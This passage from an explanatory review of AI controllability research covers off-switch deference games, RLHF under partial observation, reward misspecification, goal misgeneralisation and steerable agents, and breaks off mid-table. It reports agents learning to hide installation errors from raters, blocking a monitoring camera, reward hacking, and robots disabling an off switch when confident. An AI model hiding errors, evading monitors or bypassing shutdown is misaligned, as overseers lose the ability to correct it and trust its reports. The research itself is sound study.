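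At first the user sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code is then worth −0.75 on average, and agrees if it is 2. The agent's best policy is to ask every time, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. She still refuses on version 1.0 but agrees on version 1.1, where the average payoff is +0.5. Agreeing is a good decision for type B code and a bad one for type A. If the agent asks about type A, the code runs on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for a total of −2 + 3 = 1. If it runs type A without asking, it also gets the +1 on version 1.0, for a total of 2. The agent therefore stops asking about type A, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Asking every time would also improve on the earlier payoff, but only to 7/6.

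Making the agent less informed can also make it defer less. In another example from the paper, a programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and an assistant sees how many bugs her code has. The assistant sometimes introduces new bugs when it tries to fix them.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

Novices agree to a fix and experts refuse. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, which avoids every loss. An assistant that cannot tell "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. Going ahead in both is worth 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 in total, whereas asking is worth only 7, because experts would also refuse the useful fixes. The less informed assistant asks only when there are few bugs, which is one third of cases instead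 of two thirds.

In both examples, the change in information alters which combinations of circumstances the human and the agent can single out for action, and acting on the best combination may require the agent to ask more or less often. Garber and colleagues find the same effects when the human ignores what being asked implies, so the effects do not depend on sophisticated signalling. Whether such cases are common in practice is an open question, but the examples show that an agent does not always defer more when the human learns more, or less when the agent itself observes more.

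### A few messages

An agent with private information could share it with the human. If the agent can send enough different messages to describe everything it observes, there is a best pair of policies in which it always defers. If the human can tell the agent everything, there is a best pair in which the agent never defers. Allowing more messages cannot lower the best expected payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones, but a channel that allows too few messages can make the agent defer less.

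Suppose an agent knows which of three software patches it has, and the user knows which of four machines she has. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| User's machine | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| X | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Y | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Z | +10 | +10 | +10 |

This example is adapted from one by Garber and colleagues. Their published version ends in a tie with an agent that always waits. A slightly higher payoff for patch 3 on machine Y breaks the tie.

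With no messages, the agent does best to ask every time, and the user agrees only on machine Z, for an expected payoff of 2.50. With two possible messages, the agent can tell her whether it has patch 1 or patch 2, but patch 3 would have to share a message with one of them. Sharing would give 3.25, while installing patch 3 without asking gives 3.29, so the agent asks only about patches 1 and 2. With three messages, it can name every patch, so it asks every time, for 3.46. The payoff rises as messages are added, but the agent defers to the user less often with two messages than with none or three.

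### Learning from people who see only part

The agents discussed so far choose whether to defer while they work, but people also correct agents during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, an algorithm estimates a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the people comparing behaviour see only part of what happened, the estimated reward measures how good the behaviour looks to them, which can differ from how good it is.

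The main example is an agent whose job is to install CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general-purpose computing on its graphics chips, while raters read a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the errors.

Suppose installation succeeds half the time, and the invented payoffs are 6 for success, 0 for skipping, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden failure, because it is harder to repair. If raters see an empty log, they think there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

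| Agent's choice | True average | Average as it looks to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −1 |
| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. An agent that did not know how to hide them would have learned to install normally, so the extra skill lowers the true average from 1 to 0.5. Normal installation would look best to raters if they were suspicious enough to think that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 80% of the time.

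Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: a policy looks better than the truly best one, and raters overestimate it by more on average. The opposite mistake is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward so that raters will underestimate it less. For example, if a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, suspicious raters may think the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long reports that the raters would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when the raters' observations involve no randomness, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

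One remedy is to build the raters' limited view into the algorithm that estimates the reward. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the adjusted method found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that test did not contain enough information to identify the best policy. For instance, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so no amount of rating can reveal how much the raters would mind the hiding. The method also requires knowing what raters believe when they see each log, which nobody knows exactly outside a simulation.

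### Hiding information to help

An agent that shares the user's payoff has more reason to reveal errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) describes an assistant on a machine where logging is off. The assistant tries to install software, which works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment worth +1 if the software is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running it would be worth −0.5 on average, so she does not run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation succeeded, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the assistant's best policy is to turn logging on.

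However, the same kind of agent sometimes does best by hiding information. In another of the paper's examples, a user lists the versions of CUDA she can install. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software, and all it can do is hide entries from the list. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, she has a 25% chance of picking the right one when the assistant hides nothing. If it hides the other three, she always picks the right one.

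Emmons and colleagues count this as observation interference, because another action would have had the same effect on the machine and shown the user more. But if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. When interference is judged in this way, by the assistant's whole policy, they prove that there is always a best pair of policies that avoids it. Hiding individual entries is also unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can explain itself in a message. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter for assistants that can send text, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

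An assistant can have other reasons to interfere. It might disguise one choice as another to find out what the user prefers, if she would otherwise never reveal it. It might also simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose a user chooses between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary shows which is better, and a long manual also shows by how much. Emmons and colleagues assume that she errs more often when she believes the difference is small. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, chooses it 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1, and earns 3.86 on average.

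Garber and colleagues report a similar effect in the off-switch game. If the human ignores what she could infer from the agent's decision to ask, giving her a better view can lower the expected payoff. In one example, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An agent that chose what she could see would then have a reason to show her less.

Hiding information can limit the user's control even when it helps her. For instance, the user of the filtered list cannot choose an incompatible version to reproduce an old fault. If she does not know the assistant's policy, she also cannot tell a useful filter from a harmful one. Emmons and colleagues tested a game in which an assistant can hide products from a shopper to convey what it knows about them, but doing so destroys some of the shopper's own information. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

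### Relaxing the assumptions

Both off-switch games assume that the human and the agent share a payoff, play a single round and can consult each other without reducing that payoff. The File Deletion Game also assumes that the human is rational.

The result depends most on the assumption that the human and the agent share payoffs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building an agent that tries to maximise a person's utility is itself an unsolved problem, and proposes a way to make an agent with any goal accept shutdown. Even an agent with the right aim can have wrong beliefs. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Carey on agents that start with a mistaken view of a person's values or rationality and therefore resist correction. In the storeroom, suppose the owner errs 5% of the time but the robot thinks she errs 40% of the time. At 70% confidence, the robot calculates that waiting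 would lower the expected payoff by 1, when it would actually raise it by 2.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot can learn about the owner's wishes only from her decision. If it could check an inventory that listed exactly what she wanted to keep, it could disable the switch, read the inventory and then decide. That would be worth 7, whereas asking an owner who errs 5% of the time is worth 6.5.

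Over several rounds, the robot can learn from each of the owner's answers. If she errs 5% of the time, it stops asking her once its confidence passes 95%. If her tastes later change and the robot has not allowed for that, it will not find out by asking her. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work on other incentives to avoid shutdown that may arise over repeated rounds, but their theorems do not cover those incentives.

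Asking usually takes some of the owner's time. If that lowers her payoff by 1 per question, the robot that is 90% confident no longer gains anything by asking, even if she never makes a mistake. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the original game require free feedback.

As for rationality, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original paper models an erring human with a fixed formula and calculates the robot's best action only for normally distributed beliefs, which they consider unrealistic. They instead treat the human as a full player in the game. The simple storeroom calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution either, and it gives the same broad result that a confident robot has less reason to defer to an unreliable owner.

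Another approach makes the agent defer without relying on its uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities that guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, and extends them to several rounds. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes these utilities as lexicographic, meaning that the agent ranks its aims so strictly that no gain on a lower aim can make up for a loss on a higher one. An agent that ranked waiting for the user first would keep deferring however sure it became, and in the File Deletion Game it would earn 1 instead of 7/4.

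### When deference serves the human

Whether the user should insist on being asked every time depends on whether the agent's payoff table is right. If it is, she loses 0.75 per decision on average by insisting. But Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. In that case, the table would be a proxy reward, and her power to refuse would protect her from its errors.

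Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 corrupts the user's backups, a loss of 9, but the agent's table lists a loss of only 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking, her true average payoff is (3 − 9 + 5)/4 = −0.25. If it always asks, she refuses on both versions and loses nothing. Running the code without asking would still be the better policy, despite the agent's error, if the true loss were below 8.

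The storeroom shows the same trade-off in terms of confidence. If a robot is right 99% of the time and its owner 95%, asking her leaves her 0.4 worse off on average. But if the robot is only 70% likely to be right and believes it is 99% likely, it will clear the room without asking and leave her 2.5 worse off. Both robots are equally confident and act without asking, so she cannot tell from their behavior which one she owns.

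## Experiments that raise the ability of small trained agents

The theorems on proxy rewards show that true reward can fall as an agent improves, but not how often this happens when neural networks are trained. To measure this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained weaker and stronger agents on each, and scored them on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, agents with larger networks earned less true reward.

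### Four environments and nine proxy rewards

The traffic environment simulates cars on a highway. The agent controls the acceleration of a few cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. In the COVID environment, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent moves social-distancing rules up or down through five stages. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose environment, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

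Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three types. A misweighting includes everything the designer cares about but gets the relative importance wrong. An ontological error uses the wrong measure for a concept, such as average speed in place of journey time. An error of scope measures too small an area, such as a city's highways but not its side streets. For each proxy, the researchers varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude.

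| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | Type | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
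| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The researchers made these proxies faulty on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards go wrong. Falls were much rarer in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, which used randomly drawn rewards.

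The size of the falls is also hard to judge, because Pan and colleagues show it only in plots and do not say how many times they repeated each training run with a different random seed. For a benchmark built from these agents, they averaged each policy's true reward over 5 runs of the traffic simulator or 32 of the COVID simulator. This reduces the noise from individual simulator runs, but not the effect of a lucky or unlucky training run. One of the researchers then labelled the policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their scores. Both traffic misweightings have many problematic policies in the benchmark (7 of 10 and 9 of 12), although the table records a fall for only one of them.

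### The car on the slip road

In the best-known case, a car waits on a slip road to join a highway. The designer wants short commutes and uses the average speed of all the cars as a proxy reward. The two goals seem equivalent because faster cars arrive sooner. Agents with small networks learned to join the highway, which slows the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

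An invented example shows why stopping earns more proxy reward. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a 3-kilometre highway and one car is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 cars drive at 25 metres per second. If it doesn't, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second while it stands still for the whole 1,000-second simulation.

| | Average speed (metres per second) | Average commute (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
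| The car joins | 25.0 | 120 |
| The car stays | 28.6 | 143 |

A stopped car can lower the average speed by only a limited amount, because its speed cannot go below zero, but its journey time keeps growing while it is stopped. Average speed does not capture this growing delay. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about this kind of omission in their theorem.

In four of the nine cases, Pan and colleagues found that the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a particular network size, which they call a phase transition. The proxy reward rose sharply at the same point, so a designer who watched only that reward would see an improvement.

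### Better at protecting health, worse on the true reward

In the COVID environment, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which benefited public health and the economy. The true reward fell because it also included political cost, and strict rules may cause unrest when few people are visibly ill.

Pan and colleagues used the same environment to test better observations, increasing the rate of random testing to give the agent a more accurate picture of the epidemic. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly, plausibly because better data let the agent act before the public could see why it should. Better information helped the hotel robot follow correct orders, but here the agent used it to pursue a reward that left out politics.

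In the glucose environment, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward was based on the expected cost to a patient with little money. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At these prices, the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall, though a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer that treatment. In both environments the more capable agent protected health better, and whether it did worse overall depends on whose wishes the true reward represents.

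### Faulty rewards that did no harm

In one of the Riverraid experiments, the designer wants a high game score, but the proxy rewards the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The proxy discourages one way of scoring, destroying enemies, but the plane also earns points for passing checkpoints. Agents with more parameters generally steered better, shot less and survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints and did better on both the proxy and the game score.

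This favorable result depended on how the agents survived. Some exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running. This earns a high proxy reward without flying, but a stopped plane cannot reach a checkpoint. If more capable agents had found the bug more reliably than weaker ones, the true reward could have fallen as ability rose.

The other three harmless proxies were misweighted. The penalty was too small for acceleration in the traffic task, for harm to health in the COVID task, and for jerky movement in Riverraid. A misweighted reward still covers everything the designer cares about, so a larger network may be able to improve several of these things at once. However, the traffic agent with too small a penalty for changing lanes got worse.

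Pan and colleagues found that a faulty reward, which penalised jerky movement too little, was harmless when they gave a Riverraid agent a larger network but harmful when they trained the agent for longer. With longer training, the faulty reward and the true reward both rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the faulty one kept rising.

The researchers also checked whether a proxy's correlation with the true reward predicted reward hacking. They calculated the correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest. The proxies with the highest correlations led to no reward hacking. Average speed on the merging highway, the only proxy with a negative correlation, led to the most. For proxies between these extremes, the true reward sometimes fell despite a clearly positive correlation. The correlation was also lower for trained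 agents than for early ones, so a designer who checks a proxy early in training will overestimate how well it tracks the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore trains a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, instead of relying on one.

### What these experiments say about control

It is doubtful that the agents in two of the tests became more capable. More COVID testing and finer control of the traffic agents' acceleration barely changed the proxy reward, which the agents were trained on, although the true reward fell in both cases. These results show only that better information or finer control can change which of several policies with similar proxy rewards an agent learns, and that the new policy can have a lower true reward.

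Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a fixed reward, and no one tried to correct it by giving it an order, pressing a stop button or rewriting the reward after seeing the result. They measured how faithfully an agent carries out its designer's wish when the designer has one attempt to specify it. This is part of controllability, but it provides little evidence about deference. The agent on the slip road might have learned to merge well after some retraining on journey times, and the larger network might have learned this faster than the smaller one.

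### Whether sudden changes give any warning

The sudden changes matter because correction takes time. If the true reward fell slowly as networks grew, a designer could follow the trend and stop before the agent did much damage. Pan and colleagues conclude that following trends is not enough, and they built detectors that score how much an unknown policy's actions would differ from a trusted policy's in the same situations. The trusted policy for the merging highway had a hidden layer of only four units.

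On the merging highway, the three detectors gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the COVID agent that ignored political cost, the figures were 45%, 60% and 88%. Each detector fell below 60% in at least one of the five cases tested, so a designer who did not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect could not have relied on any of them.

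*MONA* (2025) suggests where such thresholds come from. In one of its grid worlds, agents push boxes while monitored by a camera and can cheat by blocking its view. The experimenters varied the training horizon (how many steps ahead consequences counted) and the number of boxes needed to block the camera, from one to three. When the cheat required more boxes, agents could be trained with a longer horizon before they learned it. Enlarging the grid did not have this effect, because it lengthened both the honest route and the cheat. An agent may therefore be unable to learn a complicated exploit until its planning horizon is just long enough, but a designer can predict that length only by knowing the exploit.

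Reward hacking can look sudden in one training run and still be predictable from others. *SimHack* (2026) uses a set of reference runs to learn how reward hacking develops, then predicts when it will begin in other runs. The predictions carried over to different model sizes and learning rates, and they captured which training plans would lead to reward hacking sooner. They are more useful for comparing plans than for reproducing every detail of a run.

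Sudden changes can also be improvements. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines selecting the sampled answer that a proxy scores highest. It reports cases in which true quality first fell or stayed flat as the number of samples grew, then suddenly rose.

Recent results on language models are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters came to exploit the proxy in 80–90% of cases after a preparatory stage that included examples of cheating, while a third model of similar size almost never did. In *SpecBench* (2026), more capable coding models showed less reward hacking, though even the best showed some.

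### The wrong goal from the right reward

In all these cases the reward was at fault. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. Their main example is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

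The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so it could not succeed by memorising a route. When they moved the coin from its usual place by the right-hand wall to a random but reachable one, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin.

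An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes reach it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agent with a baseline in which the coin was invisible. They plot the rates without stating them in the text, but report that the agent missed the coin less often than the baseline. So the coin influenced the agent, though not much.

When the coin had a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in the test, and raising that share helped further. Varying the coin's position within a small area also worked. The web page *coinrun videos* includes recordings of an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. It learned to fetch the coin wherever it was and still dodged the monsters. This is evidence that an agent's goal can change while its skill stays the same.

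Local variation worked less well in a maze. A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Other agents showed different versions of the problem:

- One had trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
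- Another earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish these failures from a loss of ability. In Langosco and colleagues' conference slides, the example of lost ability is an agent whose view of the game has the wrong contrast. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of an agent's route, τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is a "device" reacting by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low and, on average,

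P(τ | goal-directed) > P(τ | device)

A test of this calculation used artificial routes in a 20 by 20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the traveller was goal-directed when the route went straight to the goal's old position, and 7% when the route wandered at random after the starting point changed.

A single agent may have more than one wrong goal. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward each situation would lead to. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, while the actor just moved right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. Correcting only the critic might therefore not have fixed the agent's behaviour.

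An agent needs some skill to misgeneralise in this way, because one that has only memorised a series of moves gets stuck on a new level. But Langosco and colleagues did not compare weaker agents with stronger ones, so their results do not show that the problem grows with ability.

### How much variety is enough

The 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. They argue that such levels may not help if they are rare. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well produce that agent.

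The experiments used shares from 0.001% to 10% in three grid worlds. With standard training, a mouse that had mostly found cheese in the corner kept going to the corner until the share reached about 10%. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of the keys and chests game, but about 1% when the cheese usually lay on a dish. Unlike in Riverraid, training for much longer made the agent in the dish environment slightly more likely to pursue the goal its designer intended.

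Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a different objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the gap between an agent's return in a level and the best return possible there. A second program looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, its regret is high in mazes with cheese elsewhere, so it trains on more of those mazes. In theory, an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels.

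All the regret-based methods worked in the corner environment when only 1% of levels were varied. The most advanced one worked in every environment at every share above zero, even 0.001%. However, it calculated the best possible return exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. When the same method had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own best result so far, it did worse than standard training in the keys and chests environment. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

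The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, and Pan's experiments show how easily a reward can be wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that more capable AI systems would be better at finding or creating revealing levels. If so, greater capability could help people control agents, but the experiments did not test this.

### Old goals after retraining

If an agent has learned the wrong goal, its owner can retrain it on another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined what remains of the old goal after retraining. They trained agents for 3 million steps to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 possible pairs, and recorded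 which object the agents reached first.

The main analysis covered 108 agents. Nothing in their training indicated how to choose between two objects, but their choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco's maze agent had chosen colour over shape. Brown and Young's agents and Langosco's all used convolutional networks, the standard type for images, so the type of network alone does not determine which feature an agent will follow.

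Features of the first goal kept their value after retraining, even when they played no part in the second goal. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level and leaves unrelated features alone. Suppose that the fixed level is 4 and that the goal's shape and colour share any increase equally. An agent trains on red crosses and then on black crosses:

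| | Cross | Red | Black | Red cross in total | Black cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After red crosses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After black crosses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

After retraining, a black cross on its own attracts the agent 98% of the time. But if a red cross is also present, the agent has a 73% chance of preferring the red one under the model, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. An owner who tested only with black crosses would miss this and could conclude that the retraining had worked.

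The fitted model is more complicated than the example, since some features are easier to learn than others and training on one can change the value of another. It uses 57 numbers to describe 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A model that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order matters less than the example suggests. Brown and Young trained each agent once, with one algorithm and one type of network. They did not vary the agents' ability, so it is unknown whether old goals last longer in more capable agents.

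### Safe conduct on unfamiliar tasks

An agent can also pursue the right goal by dangerous means. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is inherently harder to transfer to new tasks than skill is. For example, a drone delivering to two neighbouring houses can take almost the same direct route to each. But if a no-fly zone is in the way, the best safe route may pass it on the left for one house and on the right for the other, so a small change in the task requires a large change in behaviour.

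Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for simple linear systems, in which

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

Here x is the state, u the action and w a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalties for different departures from the desired state, and another matrix, R, sets the cost of acting. The agent's action is K(Q)xₜ, where K(Q) is the controller for task Q. An unsafe controller is the best one for random disturbances that average out to zero, while a safe one is the best for the worst disturbances within a limit. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. A large L usually makes it harder to learn the right controller from a sample of tasks. The theorem states that

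L(safe) ≥ a³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × L(unsafe)

where the vertical bars measure the size of a matrix and a is a number up to 1 that depends on how well A, B and R line up. If a, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the multiplier is 1/(6‖A‖). For ‖A‖ = 0.01, it is about 17, so the safe controller is at least 17 times as sensitive to the task. For ‖A‖ = 0.2, it is 0.83, and the theorem no longer shows that the safe controller is more sensitive. With these values the proof also requires ‖A‖ to be below 0.26, which means that the system settles down quickly by itself. In simulations, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

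Slutzky and colleagues compared agents that learned by copying a teacher that took precautions with agents that copied one that ignored safety. They measured how far each learner's actions were from its teacher's on training tasks and new ones. They used linear systems and a simulated four-rotor drone that had to reach a target while avoiding forbidden areas or withstanding pushes. They also trained a small language model to manage customer records by copying a larger one. The precautions in this task included telling the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses.

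| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Drone | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Drone | Withstands pushes | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Drone | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On training tasks, the differences were within the variation between runs. On new tasks, the error with a safe teacher was about 119 times as large for the linear system, 6 to 8 times as large for the drone and 1.5 times as large for the customer records. Only the customer records task involves anything like a deployed agent, and it had by far the smallest gap.

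These errors measure how closely the learners copied the pilots, not how often they hit obstacles. A poor copy of a careful pilot might still hit fewer obstacles than a perfect copy of a reckless one. The learners also had no reward of their own, so the results may not apply to an agent that learns from the consequences of its mistakes. The researchers tested whether safe behavior spreads to new tasks as readily as skill does, but they did not compare weaker learners with stronger ones. Their test is still relevant to capability because developers often make agents more capable by widening the range of things they can do. Slutzky and colleagues doubt that more safety training on a limited set of tasks will close the gap, and suggest looking for task representations that make safe behavior easier to learn.

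## Experiments that try to change controllability and keep capability

In the experiments on traffic, COVID and mazes, researchers mostly changed an agent's ability or training and observed how its behaviour changed. To test whether controllability can be separated from capability, researchers have to change controllability directly and check whether the agent still does its task. They have tried giving agents a preference setting, changing how agents learn from interruptions, rewarding agents for having no preference about when they shut down, and limiting how far ahead training makes them plan.

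### Agents with a preference setting

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the parts of a reward separate. A delivery robot might have one score for speed and another for careful handling, and its user would set the weights, such as 70% speed and 30% care. A common method trains a single policy that receives the weights along with its observations. Each training episode uses new random weights, and the policy learns to increase the weighted sum of the scores. The user can then change the weights without retraining the robot.

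This is a form of steerability. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual metrics don't measure it. One, hypervolume, is the size of the region of scores that the agent's results match or beat. Another, expected utility, picks the best of all the agent's results for each set of weights and averages their values. Neither metric depends on which weights produced which result.

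Suppose two robots each make four deliveries. One follows the weights, while the other ignores them and changes its style with the weather. Each cell shows the scores for speed and care.

| Weights (speed, care) | Robot that follows the weights | Robot that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 9, 1 | 5, 8 |
| 67%, 33% | 8, 5 | 9, 1 |
| 33%, 67% | 5, 8 | 1, 9 |
| 0%, 100% | 1, 9 | 8, 5 |

Both robots produce the same four pairs of scores, so both have a hypervolume of 57 and an expected utility of 8. But the user of the second robot gets an average utility of 5.7, because its good results come at the wrong settings.

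De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose a different measure, Spearman's rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return the agent earns on it. It is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if a higher weight always brings a lower return. The first robot scores 1 on both objectives and the second scores 0.

They tested agents in Tetris, in a version of Snake with many players, and in a simplified battle-arena game between two teams of five.

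| Game | What the agent earns reward for | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0.874 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.733 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.695 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | 0.959 |
| Snake | Eating food | −0.160 |
| Snake | Eating other snakes' remains | −0.655 |
| Battle arena | Gaining experience points | 0.737 |
| Battle arena | Staying alive | 0.520 |
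| Battle arena | Destroying towers | 0.056 |

The figures for food and towers were not statistically significant. In Snake, a user who put more weight on eating remains would get an agent that did it less. The researchers suspect a badly designed reward. The reward sizes may contribute, since eating remains earns a reward of 0.01 while a collision brings a penalty of 1. Snake is fully observable, so limited sight cannot explain the reversal. Of the three games, only the battle arena hides part of the state.

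Results may have been best in Tetris for reasons other than the game itself. The researchers tuned the steerable agent's training settings only in Tetris, and they trained it there for 3 billion steps, compared with 150 million in the battle arena. In each game, they trained 30 agents per method and selected the best runs by performance, so the correlations don't show how often training produces a steerable agent.

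Like goal sensitivity, this measure depends on outcomes, so it does not show whether the agent in the battle arena tried to destroy more towers and failed. With three objectives, even a perfectly obedient agent might not score 1, because raising one weight also changes the others.

To measure how much steerability reduced performance, the researchers compared the steerable agents with ordinary PPO agents and with agents that had the same multi-objective training but could not see the weights.

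| Game | Metric | Ordinary PPO | Weights hidden | Weights visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Hypervolume | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Tetris | Expected utility | 5.68 | 5.71 | 5.82 |
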